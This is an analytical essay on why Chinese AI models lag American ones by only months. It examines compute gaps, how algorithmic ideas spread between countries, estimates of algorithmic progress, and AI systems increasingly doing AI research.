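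Expressing the gap as a percentage makes it look even smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). When each extra unit of effective compute improves a score by less than the one before, the leader's and follower's scores move closer together even though the follower still reaches each score the same number of months later.

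At the rates used above, a seven-month lag corresponds to a fourfold gap in effective compute. The gap in the worked example was about 17-fold, because the follower had a tenth of the chips and its six-month-old methods widened the gap by a further factor of 1.7. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag corresponds to a gap of only 1.5-fold. By this formula, a lab with six-month-old methods would be 1.7-fold behind even with as many chips as Anthropic, so something in the formula or the measurements must be wrong.

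### Why the lag is shorter than the formula implies

The ratio of 10 may be wrong. Chinese labs could reduce it by pooling their chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts two-thirds of its AI chips into one national project from 2026, which would leave the leading American company with only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the project. The formula then gives a lag of two to six months, depending on how fast methods spread, and in the scenario China is three to six months behind. But according to Gul, China still had dozens of competing companies in 2026, so pooling cannot explain why the lag is already short.

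Heim's point about single models is more promising, because a lab with few chips can devote a large share of them to one training run. The ratio between two models' training compute may therefore be smaller than the ratio between their labs' total compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that this is true of some Chinese labs but not others. GPT-5 took about 4.4 times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. But the compute used in the final run is evidently a poor guide to how good a model is, since the two Chinese models had almost the same ECI score and Grok 4 scored below GPT-5 despite using more than seven times as much compute.

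American open-weight models are another reason to doubt that chips explain everything. Amazon owns far more AI chips than Moonshot, but Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, though Amazon may not have put its best work into an open model.

Alexander rejects the possibility that Chinese labs also have better methods than their American rivals, and the AI Futures Project doubts it. In 2024, Liang said that China's labs needed four times the compute for the same result, but by 2026 he was saying that DeepSeek needed only a twentieth. A simpler explanation is that Chinese labs make good use of American models. Narrowing a 17-fold gap in effective compute to a fourfold one takes a factor of about four, which is roughly what Epoch AI means by "several times".

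The growth rates could also be too low. The faster the frontier moves, the shorter the lag that a given compute ratio represents. Ho and colleagues left out everything developers do to a model after its initial training, so algorithmic progress is probably faster than they estimated. But it would have to be much faster to account for the whole difference. A tenfold compute gap would produce a seven-month lag only if new methods halved the compute needed about every three months and reached Chinese labs immediately.

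The formula also assumes that a better method helps every lab equally. If larger training runs gain more from it, a follower should be further behind than the table shows, which would make the short lag harder to explain.

### What the measured lag leaves out

The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. But scaling01 notes that the list included no cybersecurity, biology or chemistry tests and almost no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

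The difference was larger still in hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, Nathan Lambert, who has followed open models closely, finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. If he is right, even a broad index understates the lag that users would experience.

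Published comparisons also leave out models that labs have not yet released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. If that delay is typical and Chinese labs release their models as soon as they finish them, the real lag is six weeks longer than the measured one. A measured lag of seven months would then become about eight and a half, still well short of 14.

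These lags all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The time Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model is the same only if both sides keep improving at a steady pace, which they did not do in early 2026. The best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier, or eight points on Epoch AI's ECI, so the frontier had risen eight points in about four months. At the frontier's average pace since late 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, that rise would have taken nearly seven months.

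In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would need until December 23, 2026 to match Mythos Preview, 8.6 months after its launch. That estimate was probably too pessimistic. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI score close to the one scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November 4, about seven months after Mythos Preview launched. However, Chinese models tend to look stronger on Artificial Analysis's tests than on the ECI.

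### If the compute gap grows

At the rates used here, every doubling of the compute gap adds 3.4 months to the lag, and every tenfold increase adds 11.4 months. If the gap doubled annually, Chinese labs would fall another 3.4 months behind each year, even if every new method reached them immediately.

Policy could change the ratio by that much. Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to 10 times, and large legal sales of Nvidia's chips would reduce it to about twice. If the countries' total stocks reached these same ratios, and methods took six months to spread, the lag would be about 20 months at 31 to one and 6 months at two to one. The chips each country already has would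 delay the change, but not for long while both stocks are growing several-fold a year.

Evaluators disagree about whether the lag is already growing. CAISI reported that it was, while Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gap in abilities had not changed much. Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap had also held steady, which would explain the stable gap in abilities. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), however, Lambert is surprised that closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more compute their makers had for training and research.

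Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that the new American data centres could widen it. It adds that the leading labs will be able to run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. If they keep the resulting methods secret, Chinese labs will have to wait longer for ideas as well as chips.

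## How algorithmic ideas travel between the two countries, and how fast

The worked example of the lag assumed that methods take six months to reach a follower, but the real delay depends on the method and how it travels.

### Papers and open models

A paper gives a rival the idea, usually the equations, and some evidence that the idea works. The main open archive received about 12,500 AI papers in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025, according to Dotterrer's essay for the Modern War Institute. But papers rarely include the training data or the many failed variations, and much of what a lab spends on experiments goes to finding those out.

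Dotterrer's examples of ideas that spread freely are the transformer, chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out its intermediate steps) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). Researchers had published all three by early 2022, before ChatGPT gave American labs a strong commercial reason to keep their discoveries secret. A year later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. The examples show that ideas spread quickly once a lab publishes them, but they are weaker evidence about how quickly labs' current discoveries spread.

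An open-weight release passes on more, because anyone can inspect the network's layout and train it further. The lab can still withhold the training data and a full account of how it made the model. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced new versions within weeks. Many Chinese companies also built on Meta's design, as Liang's interviewer noted in the conversation that ChinaTalk translated. Liang thought this was reasonable for a firm that wanted a product quickly, but he estimated that the design was two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running costs.

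### People who change jobs

A researcher who moves to a rival lab can bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which promising ideas turned out to be useless. Researchers often move between American labs, but much less often between the US and China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI, so Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent was unusual.

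DeepSeek seems to have managed without many such people. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. Dotterrer cites an analysis of R1's roughly 200 authors, which found that nearly all had attended Chinese universities and almost half had studied nowhere else. The others had presumably studied abroad, but a foreign degree doesn't imply knowledge of a company's unpublished methods.

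China also has more people than it used to who can understand and rebuild a method without outside help. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI researchers working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

### Rebuilding what a rival has shown to be possible

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success), but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek previewed R1 in November and released the full model on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1's preview.

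Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming that OpenAI started from its existing GPT-4o model and that the reasoning training added little computation. Several other labs released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. These intervals somewhat understate the delay, since OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before anyone outside the company saw it.

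DeepSeek also had a head start. It had published the reinforcement learning method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and by December it had a strong ordinary model, V3, to apply it to. OpenAI's o1 perhaps contributed mainly the knowledge that this kind of training was worth a serious effort. That counts as spillover, but DeepSeek did not have to reconstruct everything from o1.

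A case from biology has clearer dates, although no Chinese lab took part. In late 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind described the general design but not the details of the network or how it had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team had used that description to build RoseTTAFold. The team published on the same day as DeepMind's full paper, so it could not have relied on it. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on one measure of accuracy, scoring 80.3% to AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, but was still twice as far from a perfect score.

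The closest parallel from 2026 is in software security. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in early April. Its ability to support cyberattacks worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By July, three months later, the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as proficient as Mythos at finding flaws in software. Kimi K3 was still far behind at exploiting flaws, which is a different task. The case also doesn't show how Z.ai gained this ability. The company may have copied a method, trained on a rival's answers or already been working on the problem.

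### What DeepSeek gave the rest of the world

Ideas also travel from China to the West, and three of DeepSeek's are well documented. The first, multi-head latent attention (MLA), is the memory-saving method in V2. For each token in a text, a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so it can refer back to the token without processing it again. MLA stores one much shorter, compressed set and computes the keys and values from it. A chip can then handle longer texts or more users at once. The French company Mistral used MLA in Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, whose architecture closely follows that of DeepSeek's V3.

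DeepSeek modified an existing design, the mixture-of-experts model, which Google researchers had scaled up in 2017. It split the experts into many smaller ones so that the router could choose more precise combinations, and it kept some shared experts running for every token. DeepSeek credited an earlier form of the shared expert to Microsoft researchers. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, also has a shared expert. Meta could have taken the idea from either company, which shows how hard it is to trace an idea to one country once it has moved back and forth between them.

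The third is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method used for R1. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets four right, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. The usual method at the time needed a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

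Mistral used a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO for its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, also built on GRPO for Olmo 3 later that year. Their borrowing is visible because both developers publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say what they use. Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature, so they have probably tested DeepSeek's ideas, but outsiders can't tell how much they gained.

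Many developers encounter these ideas in finished models before they read about them. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Chinese open-weight models appear to be pulling ahead of American ones in how widely others use and build on them, based on measures such as downloads and the number of derivative models.

### What a copier still has to do

MLA began as one young researcher's idea, and Liang said a team then spent months getting it to work. Readers of the paper don't have to find the idea themselves, but they still have to make it run well on different hardware. Liang meant this kind of know-how when he called his team DeepSeek's real protection. It probably protects AI companies less than it protects chipmakers. In a note to the interview, ChinaTalk's editor argues that a sharp twenty-something can advance AI methods, whereas making chips takes years of industry experience.

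A lab that copies an idea may also have to spend months training a new model, and how long it waits before starting depends partly on the idea. MLA and DeepSeek's arrangement of experts change the network, so a lab would normally adopt them when it next trains a model from scratch, whereas GRPO can improve an existing model. Mistral's Magistral came less than five months after R1, while Mistral Large 3 came 19 months after DeepSeek described MLA. That difference is in the expected direction, though two models from one company don't establish a rule.

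Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and concludes that spillover has not removed the need for experiments. A lab that could copy complete recipes would have little reason to experiment so much. The two companies evidently have to check whether borrowed methods work with their own data, chips and model sizes, and they may also be testing ideas of their own.

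Absolute spending figures suggest that copying still saves a lot of money. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on research compute, excluding final training runs, as Zhipu did in the year for which it disclosed figures. Part of the gap exists because Zhipu's models are smaller, which makes experiments cheaper, and because OpenAI works on more kinds of product. But Zhipu has stayed within months of the frontier on its much smaller budget, so it has probably avoided repeating many failed experiments that other companies had already paid for.

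Economists also find partial spillovers in other industries. Epoch AI cites a paper in which a firm's market value rises 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

### Both countries are becoming more guarded

American labs have moved furthest towards secrecy. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward, but by April 2026 even Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". The US government has also tried to limit access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction that was later lifted (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Rivals cannot study a product they are unable to use, though they can still learn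 from its announcement that something is possible.

Chinese companies have moved both toward and away from open models. Baidu, once committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's choice was commercial and that the government was not pressing anyone to close models. DeepSeek intends to keep releasing its weights.

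Chinese officials nevertheless talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trade-secret theft is another channel between the two countries, and RANE reported that Beijing might make stealing or leaking Chinese AI technology an offence under its National Security Law. Ten days later Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for open source and sharing, but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them, though some observers took the call for openness as settled policy.

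In a draft published on October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. According to a state-media account described in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), a large model could face restrictions if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable. R1 used only a twenty-fifth of the threshold for training compute. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

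The draft leaves most of the channels open. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and foreigners could keep using restricted models over the internet. The commerce ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as a company files. Companies have had to register before exporting a listed technology since the day of the announcement. Within a week, the state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. For now the rules add some paperwork for Chinese labs, but they also give Beijing a procedure it could use to stop a particular release.

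### Which ideas spread fast

News that an approach works and published techniques that a lab can add to a model it already has both reach capable rivals in months, sometimes weeks. New network designs are just as easy to read about but can take more than a year to appear in a competitor's product.

The description fits data preparation and unpublished engineering much less well. In 2024 Liang estimated a fourfold gap in efficiency, partly a gap in data, which corresponds to 16 months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. This is one person's rough estimate, but it covers all the methods Chinese labs were using, whereas o1 and AlphaFold 2 are famous partly because others caught up so quickly. The known cases also leave out any method that a lab has kept secret.

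The argument that chips are the lasting advantage still holds if new methods take some time to spread. At the growth rates used earlier, a wait of 130 days for every new method adds a little under two months to a follower's lag. A large improvement that stayed secret for years would be a more serious problem for the argument, because the leader would then have a lasting advantage in methods as well as chips. Chinese labs may already depend on more than public ideas. In November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* attributed delays in rolling out models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to new limits on overseas data centres and tighter blocks on training with American models' answers, neither of which restricts access to published research.

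## How far better algorithms can replace chips

Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Researchers have measured different things under the same name, and some of the best methods save a lot of compute in a large training run but almost none in a small one.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

The usual approach is to fix a level of performance and compare how much training compute it took in different years. Ho and colleagues measured performance by loss, roughly how badly a model predicts the next word of a text it hasn't seen. Loss falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D):

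loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

They fitted this formula to models released between 2012 and 2023, but let each parameter and each token count for more over time. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so efficiency grows at the sum of the two rates. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which compounds to a saving of about 22,000-fold over the period.

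The formula treats all labs in a given year as equally good, which they are not. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho concedes that this could be a serious flaw and cites economist Parker Whitfill's argument that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with a score that combines many tests. Among models built to the same recipe in different sizes, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute:

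score = k × ln(compute) + b

Better methods raise b. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Small errors in k change this estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models alone imply a yearly factor of four, the Llama 3.1 models imply about twenty, and the full range is 1 to 50.

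A follower may care more about how quickly the compute needed to match existing performance falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Aaron Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of scores. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year at the median score, or about 60-fold in an average weighted by his own judgement. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

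A commenter on the full version of the post objected that a few models, such as Grok 3, had used far more compute than they needed, which made later models look efficient. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In February, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That estimate includes improvements developers make to a model after its initial training. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

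At the other extreme, Patel and Han report in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* a gain of only 1.57-fold a year for small models trained with public methods and data. They ran new experiments instead of comparing released models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
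| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models, many tests | 6× | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 18 months |

Some earlier answers depend on which of these figures is used. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a lab four months behind its rival would gain a factor of 2.2 from the rival's methods and should prefer them to twice as many chips, whereas at the historical pace it should prefer the chips. A tenfold compute gap would also set a follower back only 7.5 months if it got new methods immediately, which is close to the lag Epoch AI measured for Chinese models.

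Still, tenfold a year is hard to believe as a rate of invention. At that rate, DeepSeek's V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would have to be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that changes in network design could account for that. He thinks part of the gain comes from better data and part from running a few old ideas at a much larger scale.

### How much of the gain is data

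Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Switching both reduced it only about 15-fold, so the two savings overlap.

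Patel and Han argue that the main value of work on the recipes was to make very large training runs possible, since larger runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to absorb worse text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study that found the same pattern, in which filtering helped at small scale, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

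If that is right, the reduction in compute from using clean data favours the lab with fewer chips. But that lab has to get the data, and although it can download public collections, American labs do not publish the data they pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on such data, according to Epoch AI.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold saving. They started with a small transformer and swapped out one modern component at a time, such as the way it encodes word order or the rule that adjusts its parameters. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined improvements saved only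 7.9-fold because their benefits partly overlap.

They then compared the transformer with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer can compare all the words at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the scale of training runs in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, it needed about 77 times as much.

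The team extended the trend to the training runs of 2023 and attributed a 352-fold reduction in the computation needed to the original transformer, a 3.7-fold reduction to a better balance between model size and training text, and a 2.6-fold reduction to everything else. These multiply to roughly 3,400. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the size, the same inventions reduced the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 20.

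The team estimates that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose two labs both use LSTMs, one has ten times the compute of the other, and both switch to transformers at the same time. If the switch multiplies the smaller lab's effective compute by 30, it multiplies the larger lab's by about 66. Their gap in effective compute then grows from tenfold to 22-fold.

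That 22-fold gap is measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each lab's results. Measured by the compute a transformer needs, the smaller lab is still ten times behind, because the larger lab's extra gain comes from using its extra chips. Scale dependence does change how much the smaller lab can expect to gain by waiting. If past savings came mostly from using the same few methods in ever larger training runs, a lab without enough chips for larger runs won't get those savings by reading papers.

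Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of about 15 months even if new methods spread immediately, twice the lag at the tenfold rate. The short lags of Chinese models fit the tenfold rate better, but training on American models' answers could also have shortened them.

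The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results cover training runs only up to about 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer for LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two networks' trends by 25% in either direction, the exact multipliers changed, but the transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the saving. The study did not test new data or anything developers do after initial training.

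In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted inventions by hand into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. They rated each by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute a model needs without the invention divided by the compute it needs with it. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they examined had gains of less than two.

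The team then tested several inventions by training small versions of GPT-2. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain at each size. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the network share stored data) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
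| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order by rotation) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model but barely increased it in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues predicted this improvement with scale, but neither compute-dependent method had become useful by 110 million parameters. The methods classed as compute-independent also lost part of their benefit as the model grew, which doesn't fit that classification well. The experiment tested only two sizes, both very small, so it cannot show whether that decline continues.

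The gain from mixture-of-experts may depend more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues allowed. They used a fixed factor of two, taken from earlier research. Forethought points to two studies in which the gain rises with compute. Ant Group found the sevenfold saving at about 10²² operations, while the other study found a 20-fold gain for a much smaller training run. The estimates differ, but if either is right, a chip shortage would do more harm than a fixed factor of two implies.

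### Finding new methods

A lab with few chips could also try to discover its own methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute this takes. For each of 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the 36 algorithmic advances took little computation to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at a quarter of its rated speed could do in less than two days. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they did the same mathematics faster and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, required the equivalent of about 50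 H100s.

The compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that used almost none, and the speed of the hardware that researchers used grew 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, which would take six to seven weeks on those chips. DeepSeek already had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips in May 2026.

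Barnett also estimates that limiting each research team to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have prevented about half of the innovations. A limit of eight H100s per team would have had about the same effect. He thinks these figures are too high, because researchers could have run smaller experiments or used their chips for longer. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

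That conclusion is stronger than his catalogue supports. The catalogue counts every innovation equally, so it can't show whether the blocked half included the most valuable ones. It also leaves out failed attempts, and for each success it counts only the compute used in the paper that introduced the idea, not in later full-scale tests. It excludes closed labs, which do most of the compute-intensive work. By Epoch AI's count, nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, including the "derisking runs" that prepare for them.

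Those tests exist because small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many ideas look good at small scale but disappointing at large scale. Small experiments can also make good ideas look bad. A lab that tried sparse attention only on the smaller of the two GPT-2 copies would have rejected it. Forethought adds that scale makes good ideas easier to recognise, since even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin in a training run of today's size. A lab with few chips can therefore have plenty of ideas and still be slow to learn which of them matter.

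### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists put this question in terms of substitutes and complements. If researchers and chips are substitutes, a lab can make up for missing experiments with more thought. If they are complements, extra researchers soon run out of things to test. A standard formula covers both cases:

research output = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A positive ρ makes researchers and compute substitutes, and a negative ρ makes them complements. Suppose one country has four times as many researchers as its rival and a tenth of the compute, and that the two inputs have equal weight, which is only for illustration. That country produces 1.3 times as much research as its rival if ρ is 0.5, but a fifth as much if ρ is −1. A Chinese advantage in talent could therefore outweigh a shortage of compute if ρ is positive, but could make almost no difference if ρ is negative.

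In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. The two were substitutes in their basic model but complements in a second version, which measured compute relative to the size of current frontier models. In that version, a lab's chips count for less as the models it needs to test get larger.

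The second version fits the evidence on scale better, since a method that works only in large models needs large experiments. Ho also leans towards a strong compute bottleneck. He argues that economic models of AI research miss part of this bottleneck because they leave out the gains from using known methods in larger training runs. He is less sure about improvements in data, which might depend more on labour and less on chips. This matters for DeepSeek, where about half of the core researchers were working on data labelling in May 2026.

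### DeepSeek's savings and who else can use them

DeepSeek's V3 is the usual example of engineers making up for a shortage of chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million H100 chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was no better. DeepSeek achieved this with the memory-saving attention method from V2, a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer digits per number where this does little harm.

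Most of the elevenfold difference probably comes from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while the Llama model uses all of its 405 billion, which is also an elevenfold difference. Meta could have used the same design for Llama 3.1 but adopted it only in Llama 4. The difference therefore reflects a rich lab's choice to use more compute on a simpler design as much as it reflects what DeepSeek learned from scarcity.

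In an essay, Epoch AI gives one reason that labs with little compute might invent more: they have a strong motive to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a lab with an enormous training run loses more if an untested idea fails. But it also notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed the modern transformer-based language model, the laws that relate performance to scale, and reasoning models. And a lab with more compute can copy any compute-saving method that a lab with less finds, particularly if the smaller lab publishes its work.

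DeepSeek's most useful methods also work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI. If so, an American lab with more compute could gain more from copying them than DeepSeek did. Scarcity can still help a company that wants to offer a good model cheaply, because it only needs to save enough to match existing performance at a lower price than its rivals can offer.

### Chips that do research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI researchers, so a lab can use its chips to produce ideas as well as to test them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a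 year. The list price overstates what OpenAI pays to run its own models, but a lab with few chips could not give its staff a similar amount of AI without cutting experiments or service to customers.

Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A more concrete sign is that contributors to the software behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are adding very large pieces of work more often. The share of working days on which they did so rose from about 2% to 8% in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

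None of these figures measures how much faster the labs discover new methods. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, collected researchers' estimates of their own productivity gains, which were about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in METR's own study. Both reports advised caution. Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had led its staff to add eight times as many lines of code, but more code does not mean proportionally more research.

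In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the company's usual trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect grew very quickly or he used a looser standard.

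Automated research could make a compute gap more important in two ways. If AI can replace human researchers, China's supply of trained people becomes less of an advantage, because a lab with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally demanding model. If experiments remain the bottleneck, those copies will need compute to test their ideas, and the lab with more chips can run more tests. A lab that is behind would still benefit from whatever its rivals published, but they may publish less. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, according to Globaïa's summary of the assessment.

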